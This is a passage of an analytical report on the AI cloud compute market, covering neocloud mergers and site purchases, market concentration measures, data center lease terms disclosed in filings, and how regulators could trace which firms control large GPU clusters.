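Some of these purchases work like small additions to capacity. Nebius bought Inferize, a startup founded in January 2026 that shortens the time GPUs sit idle while a model loads, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia-Backed Nebius Acquires Inferize To Reduce Idle GPU Costs*. Nebius therefore needs fewer spare chips to handle a surge in demand. Smaller neoclouds are making similar purchases. Prime Intellect, which investors valued at $1 billion in July 2026, has bought an inference startup in what Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* calls "a very crowded market".

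Lightning AI, a software company that lets developers rent GPUs without dealing with dozens of vendors, merged with Voltage Park, which owned a large stock of them. Voltage Park had announced in 2023 that it was acquiring 24,000 Nvidia H100s. The merger was completed in January, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Voltage Park. The number of firms running chips stayed the same, but Lightning AI now has a reason to send developers to its own machines first.

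Software purchases could matter for public oversight in a way that a count of operators doesn't capture. Kestrel, the invented neocloud of the earlier examples, already knows how many chips its customer Orrery rents. If Orrery also schedules and tracks its training runs with Kestrel's software, Kestrel could learn the number and size of those runs, though its contracts might forbid it to look. A neocloud that buys a scheduling company may therefore become more useful to a regulator than one that buys a rival. That depends on customers using the software on the neocloud's own chips, but Verdict's *Nscale to acquire Anyscale in full-stack AI cloud push* reports that Anyscale's customers will keep their choice of infrastructure.

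### Buying sites for their power

Amazon has billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in warehouses because it lacks power and other things it needs to install them, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech's Big Plans*. When companies have chips but not enough power to run them, a site that already has a grid connection is expensive.

Core Scientific's purchase in Muskogee shows how precisely companies now price power. In Bitcoin We Trust's *A Bitcoin Miner Sold 3,374 BTC and Kept Just 32* reports that the seller would receive another $40 million if a further 40 MW of firm power became available before the end of 2026. That is $1 million per megawatt, about the same rate as the main purchase.

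Several bidders competed for Pyote and Tarbush, the two Texas sites of Poolin, a bitcoin miner that filed for bankruptcy in July 2026. The Block reports that an opening bidder offered $52 million for the pair and that Hut 8, another former miner, won with $140 million. That was $3 million more than the combined backup bids of $36.5 million for Pyote and $100.5 million for Tarbush. The backup bidder for Tarbush was acting for Fluidstack, a neocloud that already leases a site in Louisiana from Hut 8.

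In early November, Hut 8 (2026) described signed agreements for up to $180 million, covering up to 230 MW, and expected the sale to close as early as the fourth quarter. It seems not to have closed by early December. At $180 million, Hut 8 would pay about $0.8 million per megawatt if it gets all the power approvals it needs.

According to Amir's *Cracks in the crypto world?* (2026), the data center developer AiOnX bought its stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets to convert mines into data centers for hyperscalers. Operators are buying sites too. Nscale signed an agreement to acquire AIPCorp for a campus in West Virginia, where it hopes to generate 8 GW or more of its own power (Nscale, 2026). IREN bought the Spanish developer Nostrum, which has about 490 MW of secured grid capacity, according to ServerNews' *Iren вышла на рынок Европы, CoreWeave освоила 1 ГВт мощностей*.

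Hut 8 is paying American Bitcoin, a miner it majority-owns, to vacate space that Hut 8 wants for AI at its own sites. Bloomberg's *Trump family-backed American Bitcoin to receive up to $460 million* reports that the money will arrive over 36 months. Only $25 million is unconditional, and the rest depends on American Bitcoin, whose founders include two sons of President Trump, moving out.

None of the sellers was an AI cloud, so their sales did not change the number of operators, but they did reduce the number of firms that own powered sites and could lease them out. If Fluidstack still wants space at Tarbush, it will have to negotiate with Hut 8.

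Buying sites also accounts for little of the growth. CoreWeave added more than 900 MW of contracted power between July and September 2026, while the Muskogee and Poolin sites together total at most 670 MW.

### Who has entered, and from where

New firms have probably arrived faster than old ones have left. Fierce Network's *Thunderheads or happy little clouds?*, which looks back on 2025, credits the AI boom with more than 50 new cloud companies. McKinsey has counted more than 100 neoclouds and Elon Musk spoke of "200+ neoclouds" in October 2026, but the definitions differ too much for the two figures to prove growth. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* even lists Core Scientific, a landlord, among the leading neoclouds.

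Several companies entered the market by acquisition. The asset manager Brookfield set up Radiant to rent out AI chips and merged it with Ori, a London cloud company. The merged company was valued at $1.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Brookfield's new AI unit Radiant valued at $1.3 billion after merger* (2026). The video platform Rumble agreed to buy Northern Data, a German computing company that used to mine bitcoin. Before the two signed, Rumble cut its offer from 2.319 of its shares per Northern Data share to 2.0281, about an eighth less, according to The Energy Mag's *Northern Data Moves Forward With Rumble Merger After Exchange Ratio Cut* (2025). The companies expected to close the deal in the second quarter of 2026. In both cases, a firm with other interests took over an operator that went on running chips.

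The largest entrant is SpaceX, a rocket and satellite internet company that acquired the AI developer xAI in 2026 and now rents computing capacity to Anthropic, Google and others. The Daily Upside reports that its AI unit had revenue of $7.6 billion in its latest quarter, mostly from these rentals. That implies at least $3.8 billion in rental revenue, so SpaceX probably earned more from renting out compute than CoreWeave, whose revenue in the third quarter was $3.7 billion. SpaceX is not a neocloud, because renting out chips is not its main business, so a regulator's list of neoclouds would omit what may be the biggest seller of computing capacity outside the hyperscalers.

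AI developers may also become operators. On December 1, 2026, Hut 8 leased a site with about 200 MW of utility power directly to an unnamed developer of leading AI models, for $7.2 billion over 18 years, according to The Block's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2 billion data center lease* (2026). The developer might run its own chips there or bring in a cloud company. If it runs them itself, the number of operators rises by one and a neocloud loses a possible customer.

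New operators help a customer only if the customer trusts them. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data software company Databricks, found just one neocloud that isolated customers from one another well enough for him to consider using it. He wrote that some of the "top" neoclouds lacked a basic understanding of how to do this, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. That is one buyer's opinion, but it suggests that a list of 200 operators could leave a careful customer with very little choice. A long list also gives a sanctioned buyer more chances to find a careless operator.

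### Capacity by firm

Counting operators gives CoreWeave the same weight as a firm with 500 chips, so the count is a poor measure of who controls the compute. The power figures that companies report are a better guide, though they don't all measure the same thing.

| Firm | Role | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave | Operator | Over 1.7 GW active and over 4.6 GW contracted, September 2026 |
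| Nebius | Operator | 3.5 GW contracted, mid-2026 |
| IREN | Operator and site owner | About 23,000 GPUs and a 5 GW power portfolio, May 2026 |
| Core Scientific | Landlord | 485 MW billed, September 2026 |
| Hut 8 | Landlord | 1,330 MW under construction, September 2026 |
| OpenAI | End customer | 1.9 GW in use, end of 2025 |

The rows can't be added together because landlord, operator and customer each report the same building. Nearly all of Core Scientific's 485 MW is also counted in CoreWeave's 1.7 GW, and some of CoreWeave's power is also counted in OpenAI's. According to measuredai, CoreWeave had 49 data centers at the end of March 2026 and leased essentially all of them.

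Contracted power also reflects operators' plans more than the compute they have running. CoreWeave runs a little over a third of the power it has contracted. It doubled its active power in the first nine months of 2026, according to its *Disciplined Growth at Scale Drives Record Third Quarter Revenue and Expanding Margins* (2026). I/O Fund, an investment site, notes that little of CoreWeave's and Nebius's contracted power is running. Hut 8 expects its first AI hall to be ready in the second quarter of 2027. Nebius fell behind at a New Jersey site that serves Microsoft after the site's operator shut off temporary power early, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*.

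Hyperscalers rarely publish comparable figures, so the best comparison comes from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates who owns the world's AI chips. It counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same number of calculations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings alone at about 5 million, a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Chinese companies together hold just over 5 percent. The five largest hyperscalers held 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to data Epoch AI published in April 2026.

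Epoch's figures do not list CoreWeave separately, but its share can be roughly estimated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, or about 0.9 million per gigawatt. CoreWeave then had about 0.85 GW running. If it had as many H100-equivalents per gigawatt as OpenAI, its total was nearly 0.8 million, or 4 percent of the world's total. Voltage Park's 24,000 chips would be about 0.1 percent.

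The number of operators rose between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while compute became more concentrated. Dozens of neoclouds opened, but the share of compute held by firms other than the five hyperscalers fell from 37 percent to 29 percent.

Ownership figures may understate the hyperscalers' position. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes chips to the cloud company that has them, whoever the customer is, and notes that Microsoft rents compute from neoclouds and resells it. IREN has a five-year contract with Microsoft worth $9.7 billion, and Nebius has one with Meta worth $12 billion. These neoclouds are separate companies that regulators can inspect, but much of their capacity is unavailable to other customers.

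The gap between hyperscalers and neoclouds is just as wide in new construction. The Daily Upside cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that the world outside China will add 51 GW of data center capacity in 2027, most of it for hyperscalers. CoreWeave's total contracted power equals 9 percent of that addition.

### How the concentration index treats each kind of merger

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, gives large firms extra weight. A firm with 40 percent of a market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 percent each together add 400.

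Suppose four neoclouds have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, and Kestrel has the 20 percent share. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. The effect of an acquisition by Kestrel on the index would depend on what it buys.

| Event | Operators | Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any deal | 4 | 3,000 |
| Kestrel buys the neocloud with 10 percent | 3 | 3,400 |
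| Kestrel buys Millrace, its landlord | 4 | 3,000 |
| Fifty tiny neoclouds enter and take 5 percent between them | 54 | 2,708 |

The horizontal merger raises the index by 400, which is twice 20 times 10. The purchase of Millrace does not change the index, because Kestrel still rents out the same share of the chips. The last row assumes that the four original firms lose customers in proportion to their size. The number of operators rises more than thirteenfold, while the index falls by only a tenth. If the 50 newcomers later failed, 93 percent of neoclouds would have disappeared, but the market would be no more concentrated than before they entered.

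An authority could still find a problem with the Millrace purchase in the market for space that neoclouds can lease. If four landlords each offer a quarter of that space, the index for landlords is 2,500. If Kestrel buys Millrace and keeps its halls for itself, three landlords remain for everyone else, and the index for the space others can rent is 3,333. The authority would treat that as an increase only if it thinks Millrace's halls have left the market. Kestrel would probably argue that they haven't, because it no longer competes for the other three landlords' space.

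Epoch's figures imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of at least about 1,150 for the world's AI chips, even if the four largest hyperscalers after Google were the same size. A merger between CoreWeave, at 4 percent, and an operator with 24,000 H100s would add about one point. Ten such mergers would add only about 11 points, although a startup trying to rent a small cluster would certainly notice them.

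The count and the index are useful for different questions. The count matters to a front company looking for a careless operator such as Tern. Both can mislead Orrery, because few operators could offer it 100 MW at one site.

### Forecasts of a handful of survivors

In late 2025 Kevin Cochrane of Vultr predicted that a handful of neoclouds and alternative clouds would hold "more than 80%" of the market for Nvidia and AMD GPUs in 2026. According to Fierce Network, he expected the winners to stand out chiefly for their ability to raise capital, build large clusters quickly and attract the biggest AI customers.

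Taken literally, the forecast could not have come true. At the end of 2025, chips Google designed itself made up nearly 4 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, so at most 16 million came from Nvidia and AMD. The other four hyperscalers held about 9 million, more than half of them Nvidia chips, and Google held about 1 million from other designers. Hyperscalers therefore owned at least a third of the Nvidia and AMD chips, and probably much more. They were also adding most of the new capacity, so neoclouds could not have reached 80 percent within a year.

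Cochrane may have meant 80 percent of what neoclouds sell. ServerNews' *Объём мирового рынка неооблаков достигнет $400 млрд к 2031 году* reports that Synergy put neocloud revenue at $9 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. CoreWeave's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $2.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so its fourth-quarter share was probably between 15 and 23 percent. For CoreWeave and four other firms to hold 80 percent, the other four would have needed over $5 billion in revenue. Nebius had about $150 million in the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI, which Synergy has ranked first, might account for much of that $5 billion, but it rents most of its chips from others.

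By this measure, the market was not close to Cochrane's forecast when he made it, but the largest contracts since then support his forecast more. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026), and CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of future revenue under contract in September. If the money arrives and the data centers get built, a few firms could become much larger than the rest without buying any competitors.

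Gartner forecasts that 80 percent of neoclouds will stop operating independently, which is a claim about survival, not market share. CNA gave the deadline as 2032, while ITPro's *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns* gives 2030. Starting from 200 firms in October 2026, meeting the forecast would take about three exits a month by 2030, or about two a month by 2032. The deals in the table removed two firms in two years. Even allowing for unreported failures, the pace would have to rise enormously.

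Gartner could also be right while the number of operators stays high. If 160 of the 200 disappeared by 2030, but 50 new ones opened every year and half of those survived, there would still be about 140. That many openings seems unlikely, since the lack of money that would close old firms would also discourage new ones, but forecasts about today's neoclouds don't determine how many companies regulators will have to deal with in 2030.

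Gartner expects spending on rented AI computing to grow too slowly for most providers to recover the cost of their chips before the next generation replaces them. CoreWeave earned $207 million from operations in the third quarter of 2026 but paid $846 million in interest, and it expected to pay more than $1 billion in interest in the fourth. Gartner's argument is weaker if old chips keep their customers, as CoreWeave's six-year-old A100s have, because providers then have longer to recover the cost.

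### What the fall in AI shares did to deals

Neocloud shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. CoreWeave's shares fell 38 percent in one month, ITPro reports, and by December 4 a fund holding neocloud shares had lost about half its value since the start of the year, according to newmoney's *Sell-off στο AI cloud*. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN each rose by 20 percent or more on November 23, when Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive. Investors evidently think Nvidia's support matters a great deal to these companies.

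Some neoclouds have struggled to go public. In October the Australian neocloud Firmus dropped its planned listing amid doubts about its $30 billion valuation. Shares in the South Korean neocloud Elice fell more than 30 percent after their debut, and investors resisted the $30 billion valuation that Nscale wanted for its own listing. GlobalData, the research firm behind IT-Online's article, expects mergers to speed up if Nscale and Lambda fail to list successfully, because neoclouds without strong backing will have to merge or find a buyer.

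Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers, and he predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among neoclouds. He runs SpaceX, which competes with those firms and had just secured $40 billion of debt for Nvidia GPUs. CoreWeave and Hut 8 both arranged new loans during the third quarter, but those came before his remark, so they don't disprove it.

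Tight credit favors the largest neoclouds because they can raise cash from their customers. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits in the last three months of 2026, roughly eight times its interest bill for the period. An operator with 20 MW and a dozen small customers could hardly raise money this way.

Deals for sites continued while neocloud shares were still far below their earlier levels. On December 1, Hut 8 signed its $7.2 billion lease and its agreement with American Bitcoin. It expected to pay for the project without issuing new shares, and its share price rose more than 12 percent that morning. An 18-year lease to a developer that lenders trust is a safer investment than a neocloud's shares.

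No two large neoclouds seem to have merged since share prices fell. Lower prices make targets cheaper, but the most likely buyers are other neoclouds, which would pay with their own fallen shares. Sellers who remember a higher price also tend to wait. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted by ITPro, expects 2027 to be "a consolidation year for a few".

A neocloud can also disappear without anyone buying it. If Kestrel defaults and its lenders hire another operator to run its chips, one fewer company decides who can rent chips, even though no shareholders vote and there may be no merger for an antitrust authority to review. The lenders have a strong incentive to pick an operator that is already large.

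## Who controls a data center leased from a former miner

The lease largely determines what happens to a cluster when its operator defaults. Most leases are private, but listed companies must publish their important contracts, and some landlords have filed their leases with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Readers can use the clauses in these filings to test the view that contracts matter more than mergers.

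### What a hosting lease contains

The fullest example is in Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), which includes CoreWeave's lease of a building at Ellendale, North Dakota. CoreWeave already had two leases there, each for about 15 years, that together covered 250 MW of computing equipment. Applied Digital (2025) expected about $7 billion in revenue from them, or nearly $1.9 million per megawatt per year. They came with an option on another 150 MW, which matches the combined capacity of the new building's six 25 MW halls.

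CoreWeave pays Applied Digital a fixed monthly rent (a "license fee" in some hosting contracts) for every kilowatt it has reserved, whether or not it uses the power. The rate rises each year. Applied Digital redacted the rate, but Hut 8's leases in Texas start at about $125 per kilowatt per month, and at that price a 25 MW hall would cost $3.1 million a month. CoreWeave also pays for the whole building's electricity at cost, so changes in the price of electricity don't affect Applied Digital. At an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one hall at full load would add about $0.9 million a month, not counting cooling.

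CoreWeave can extend the lease three times, by five years each. It can also leave early, but only by paying all the remaining base rent, so it would save little besides the cost of electricity.

The chips belong to CoreWeave or to whoever finances them. Landlords can sometimes claim a tenant's property when rent goes unpaid, but Applied Digital, the landlord, has waived that right, so a lender that takes the chips after a default does not have to compete with it for them. A bank that forecloses on the building has to honor the lease as long as CoreWeave is not in default.

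Applied Digital guards the building around the clock, controls entry with key cards and may film everyone who comes and goes. It also maintains the liquid cooling and power equipment that serve CoreWeave's halls. CoreWeave may enter at any hour. Applied Digital redacted the terms on which its own staff may enter.

As landlord, Applied Digital physically controls the power at Ellendale but seems to have very little right to shut it off. Millrace, in the earlier example, could cut off a tenant that didn't pay, but the published text of the Ellendale lease gives Applied Digital no such right. If CoreWeave defaults, Applied Digital can end the lease and sue for damages. Applied Digital has also promised not to do anything, without CoreWeave's consent, that would reduce the electricity it has to supply. If the electric utility agrees, CoreWeave can take over the utility contract, and Applied Digital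 would then have no further rights under it.

The landlord also cannot choose who uses the chips. CoreWeave needs Applied Digital's consent to sublet the halls, but Applied Digital may not unreasonably refuse. CoreWeave can let customers install their own machines in the halls without asking, and Applied Digital presumably has even less basis to object when CoreWeave rents out its own chips over a network. The sanctions clause covers CoreWeave and its affiliates, owners and staff, but not its customers. Those customers must obey the law, but nothing in the published text requires Applied Digital to check who they are.

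The tenant can also change without a merger. In March 2026 CoreWeave refinanced its debt on two other Ellendale buildings, and Applied Digital (2026) reports that the new debt received a credit rating of A3, compared with BB for CoreWeave itself. The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade* (2026) reports that, as part of the change, CoreWeave moved lease obligations for some halls to a subsidiary. An official relying on the original leases would now have the wrong tenant for those halls. CoreWeave backed the subsidiary with conditional guarantees and a $50 million letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay.

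### Who may buy the landlord

The Ellendale lease also limits who can own the building. Until the last hall opens, Applied Digital may sell it only to an affiliate. After that, a buyer needs CoreWeave's approval unless it has experience with similar data centers, has at least as much net worth as the landlord had when it signed the lease, and isn't in a major legal dispute with CoreWeave.

It also can't be a "Tenant Competitor". The lease defines this as any company that CoreWeave names as a competitor in its latest annual or quarterly report, plus a limited number of others that CoreWeave can add by letter. If Applied Digital has already signed or announced a deal with a company that was not on the list, CoreWeave cannot block the deal by adding that company afterward.

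CoreWeave writes the list of companies that may not buy its landlord. The clause binds only the subsidiary that acts as landlord for this building, but the lease counts indirect control as control, so a rival's purchase of all of Applied Digital would probably breach it too. The clause does not stop CoreWeave from buying the landlord itself. If many leases have similar clauses, existing tenants are the most likely buyers of their landlords, because the clauses rule out other neoclouds and presumably hyperscalers. Core Scientific's board similarly told shareholders that CoreWeave's leases would deter rival bidders.

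Tenants can also get a claim on unbuilt space. At River Bend, Hut 8's campus in Louisiana, Fluidstack rents 245 MW and has a right of first offer on a possible 1,000 MW expansion, according to a footnote in an announcement by Hut 8 (2026). Hut 8 would have to offer that space to Fluidstack before looking for another tenant. A right of first refusal would instead let the holder match another party's offer. Either right lets a tenant slow a competitor's expansion without paying rent on the space.

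### Four companies at Beacon Point

Hut 8 originally planned Beacon Point, a site in Nueces County, Texas, for its mining affiliate American Bitcoin. In May 2026 it leased the first phase to an AI tenant it described only as a company with a high investment-grade credit rating. On July 20, Hut 8 (2026) announced that the same tenant had taken the second phase. Eight days later the Financial Times named the tenant as Nvidia, citing five people familiar with the deal, according to Reuters' *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports* (2026).

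The Wall Street Journal reported the rest of the chain on August 31, and The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal* lays it out. Hut 8 builds the data center and leases it to Nvidia. Lambda buys chips from Nvidia, installs them there and sells the computing to Anthropic. The data center is not running yet. Hut 8 expects to get grid power in early 2027 and to finish the first hall in the third quarter of that year.

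The published figures for the site look inconsistent because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 MW | Grid power for the whole campus |
| 704 MW | Power for the computers in both phases |
| About 350 MW | Capacity that Lambda will provide to Anthropic, roughly one phase |
| $9.8 billion | 15 years of rent for one phase |
| $19.6 billion | 15 years of rent for both phases |
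| $50.2 billion | 30 years of rent for both phases, if the tenant renews three times |
| $35 billion | Six years of computing for Anthropic |

The rent rises by 3 percent a year, so $9.8 billion over 15 years implies about $527 million in the first year, or $1.5 million per megawatt of computing capacity. If the same increases continue for another 15 years, the total reaches $25.1 billion per phase, which matches Hut 8's figure with all renewals included. About 60 percent of the "$50 billion" in the headlines is therefore rent that Nvidia has not promised to pay.

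Anthropic's $35 billion is nearly $17 million per megawatt per year. If its contract and the lease on one phase start together, rent over the contract's six years comes to about $3.4 billion, or about a tenth of what Anthropic pays. The rest covers chips, electricity, staff and the profits of the companies in between. Nvidia would then still owe about $6.4 billion in rent on that phase, for nine years in which Anthropic has made no commitment. CNA's *Hut 8 signs about $10 billion AI data center lease in Texas* quotes Hut 8's chief executive as saying the contract allows "no termination for convenience", so Nvidia couldn't end it at will. According to The Energy Mag, the companies have not disclosed who bears the risk once Anthropic's contract ends.

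Hut 8 benefits from this long commitment even if the computing business does badly. It borrowed $4.25 billion for the first phase at about 6.1 percent, secured only by the project, while Burch and Margulies put the borrowing cost of the leading neoclouds at about 9 percent. The difference comes to more than $120 million a year in interest.

Reports disagree on who holds the lease. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026), Lambda holds it, and Nvidia has a separate arrangement with Hut 8 to secure the capacity. Nvidia is the more likely leaseholder because Hut 8 said its tenant had a high investment-grade rating. That fits Nvidia much better than Lambda, a private company that was in talks to raise up to $3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic seals US$35 billion cloud-computing deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda*.

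If Lambda holds the lease, Nvidia's control depends on its separate arrangement. If Nvidia holds it, Lambda is in effect Nvidia's subtenant, and an ordinary sublease would let Nvidia take back the halls if Lambda stopped paying, or find another operator when the sublease ended. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, says Nvidia could sublease the property to neoclouds that buy its chips, so Nvidia may already be choosing an operator for the second phase, which has no reported customer. If Hut 8's lease resembles the one at Ellendale, Hut 8 would probably have no say in the choice of end customers.

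### Google's guarantees for Fluidstack

Google has promised to cover some of Fluidstack's rent at three sites that Fluidstack leases from former miners or their joint ventures. The figures come from law firms that worked on the deals. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) covers TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in New York, and Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $3 Billion in Contracted Revenue* (2025) covers Cipher's Barber Lake site in Texas. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack* covers Abernathy, also in Texas.

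| Site | Power for computers | Initial term | Rent over that term | Google's guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lake Mariner | Over 360 MW | 10 years | $6.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Over 160 MW | 10 years | $3 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | 25 years | $9.5 billion | $1.3 billion |

Google has guaranteed $5.9 billion in all. The guarantees cover nearly half the rent at Lake Mariner and Barber Lake but only 14 percent at Abernathy, where the lease is much longer. They support the landlords' construction loans, so they presumably need to last only until the landlords have repaid most of that debt. In return, Google received warrants for about 14 percent of TeraWulf, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*. Warrants carry no votes until the holder uses them to buy shares.

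The guarantee doesn't seem to have raised the rent. Fluidstack pays an average of about $1.9 million per megawatt per year at Lake Mariner and Barber Lake, roughly what CoreWeave pays at Ellendale and Nvidia pays at Beacon Point. The comparison is rough because the leases differ in length and in who pays for upkeep, but it suggests that a strong guarantor mainly helps a landlord borrow.

TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) requires TeraWulf's subsidiary to warn Google before ending Fluidstack's lease over a breach, and lets Google pay the overdue rent or fix the problem itself. If Fluidstack becomes insolvent or fails to pay, Google has 30 days to verify this and decide what to do.

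- It can pay what Fluidstack owes and take over the lease as the new tenant.
- It can let the lease end and pay the landlord a termination fee.
- If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google can keep paying the rent and decide later.

During the first six years, Google cannot choose to pay the termination fee once the halls contain enough equipment to draw at least half the planned power. It would have to take over the lease, either immediately or after paying the rent for a period. If Fluidstack went bankrupt in year three with the halls nearly full, for example, Google would have to become the tenant.

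Paying the fee would make Google a part owner of the landlord, with a share equal to the fee divided by the cost of developing the site. If the site cost $2 billion and the fee were $500 million, Google would own a quarter of the landlord. This would happen without a merger proposal or, at that point, a vote by TeraWulf's shareholders.

While Fluidstack pays, nothing in the published agreement lets Google refuse one of Fluidstack's customers. If Google took over the lease, it would decide which customers stay, with one exception. A customer whose contract with Fluidstack requires at least 200 MW can stay on commercially reasonable terms for up to 12 months, or until the initial lease ends if that is sooner. Orrery's 100 MW cluster would be too small to qualify. This resembles the earlier example of a guarantor with its own AI lab, except that Google gains this power only if Fluidstack defaults.

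Cipher's *Recognition Agreement* (2025) has nearly the same terms, but after a default it gives Cipher and Google 90 days to agree on a new tenant for Barber Lake, and Google can reject any candidate. If the two companies don't agree, Google has much the same choices as at Lake Mariner.

Neither agreement names the end customer. Anthropic is a plausible candidate, because Sacra's *Fluidstack Anchors Anthropic Data Centers* reports that Fluidstack is building data centers for it in Texas and New York. The customers may own the machines, since the agreement with TeraWulf provides for customers' equipment in the halls and for Google possibly buying some of it. Fluidstack could therefore run a cluster without owning the building or the chips.

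TeraWulf and Fluidstack are developing the Abernathy site as a joint venture, so Fluidstack, the operator, has a stake in its own landlord. A third company, Aligned, leases out the land, according to an agreement filed with TeraWulf's *Form 10-K*.

### A miner that owns the chips, and a small landlord

IREN is both landlord and operator, as a merged company would be, but it got there by buying chips. It owns its sites and the GPUs in them, and its five-year contract with Microsoft, worth about $1.9 billion a year, is for computing rather than space. In July 2026 IREN signed another $2.8 billion of cloud contracts and raised its target for AI cloud revenue to more than $4 billion, according to The Block's *Hut 8 fully commercializes 1 GW Texas AI campus* (2026). Microsoft would account for nearly half of that target.

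IREN controls physical access, the power and the machines, but Microsoft decides whose work runs on the capacity it rents. If Microsoft resells that computing, as it does with some other neocloud capacity, IREN may never have dealt with the company running a model there. When the contract expires, IREN will have an advantage over a landlord whose tenant leaves with its equipment, because it will still have the chips, with any debt on them, and can look for another customer at once.

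RTTNews (2026) reports that a Blockfusion subsidiary signed a 15-year lease with CoreWeave for space in a former power plant in Niagara Falls, New York. The companies did not disclose the price. CoreWeave can renew the lease twice, for five years each time, and has a separate agreement on expansion. CoreWeave is the anchor tenant of Blockfusion's campus, which is one of dozens of CoreWeave sites.

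Blockfusion also plans to go public by merging with Blue Acquisition Corp. If its lease has an ownership clause like the one at Ellendale, the merger might have to satisfy CoreWeave's conditions too. CoreWeave would have little reason to object, since a listing could help Blockfusion pay for the building. Both companies benefit if Blockfusion has enough money, and a large tenant would care who buys its landlord for the same reason.

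### The four questions applied

The table applies the earlier four-part test of control to the four arrangements. It assumes that Nvidia holds the Beacon Point lease, that the operators have borrowed against their chips, and that the unpublished leases resemble the one at Ellendale. The entries for IREN follow from its ownership of the sites and chips.

| | Beacon Point | Fluidstack at TeraWulf and Cipher | IREN and Microsoft | Blockfusion and CoreWeave |
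| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse a customer | Lambda, and perhaps Nvidia | Fluidstack | Microsoft, for the capacity it rents | CoreWeave |
| Switch the cluster off | Lambda | Fluidstack | IREN | CoreWeave |
| Block a sale of the site | Nvidia | Google, to some extent | IREN's lenders | CoreWeave |
| Take over after the operator defaults | Nvidia for the space, Lambda's lenders for the chips | Google for the space, the chips' owners or lenders for the chips | IREN's lenders | Blockfusion for the space, CoreWeave's lenders for the chips |

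Google's influence over a sale comes from the guarantee. TeraWulf's subsidiary and Cipher's each need consent to transfer their agreements with Google from both Google and Fluidstack, who can't withhold it unreasonably. A buyer of the building would probably want the guarantee, because the construction lenders rely on it, and would need that consent to get it.

The table lists none of these rights as held by Hut 8, TeraWulf or Cipher. They own valuable sites but have signed away most control over the halls in exchange for rent that lenders consider reliable. They still control the space they have not leased, and they regain control of the halls when the leases end, which could be 30 years from now at Beacon Point.

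The table partly supports the view that contracts matter more than mergers. Nvidia and Google gained rights over large clusters without buying the landlord or the operator, but most of those rights apply only if someone fails to pay. Otherwise, the operator chooses the customers and runs the machines in three of the four arrangements. Beacon Point could be an exception if Nvidia's agreement with Lambda includes a say over customers.

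### How many firms an official would have to ask

Officials who notice a building's enormous electricity bill and want to know what is running there may have to question several firms, depending on where they start. The landlord can name only its tenant, the tenant can name the next firm in the chain, and only the end customer knows which model it is training.

| Cluster | Starting at the building | The same, after landlord and operator merge | Starting at the operator |
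| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beacon Point | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Fluidstack at TeraWulf or Cipher | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Blockfusion and CoreWeave | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| IREN, if Microsoft uses the chips itself | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| IREN, if Microsoft resells the computing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hut 8's December 2026 lease, if the AI developer runs its own chips | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A merger between Hut 8 and Lambda would save officials two steps at Beacon Point. The merged company would be both Nvidia's landlord and its subtenant, so it could tell officials about Anthropic immediately. Officials would still have to ask Nvidia whether it has a veto over customers. A merger would save one step at the TeraWulf, Cipher and Blockfusion sites. At IREN there is nothing to merge, and IREN can't resolve the remaining uncertainty, which is about Microsoft's customers.

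The chain in the last row is shorter because Hut 8 leased that site directly to an AI developer (Hut 8, 2026), not because of a merger. The developer will pay about $2 million a year per megawatt of grid power, compared with about $1.3 million at Beacon Point. It is probably paying more to get the site sooner. EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) reports that the power is already connected and that Hut 8 aims to finish by the second quarter of 2027.

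If officials start with a list of operators, none of these mergers saves them a step, because they can ask Lambda or CoreWeave directly without going through the landlord. A merger helps when there is no such list, or when an operator has stayed off it, and officials can find only the building. Even then, it saves them one or two questions that each have a one-word answer.

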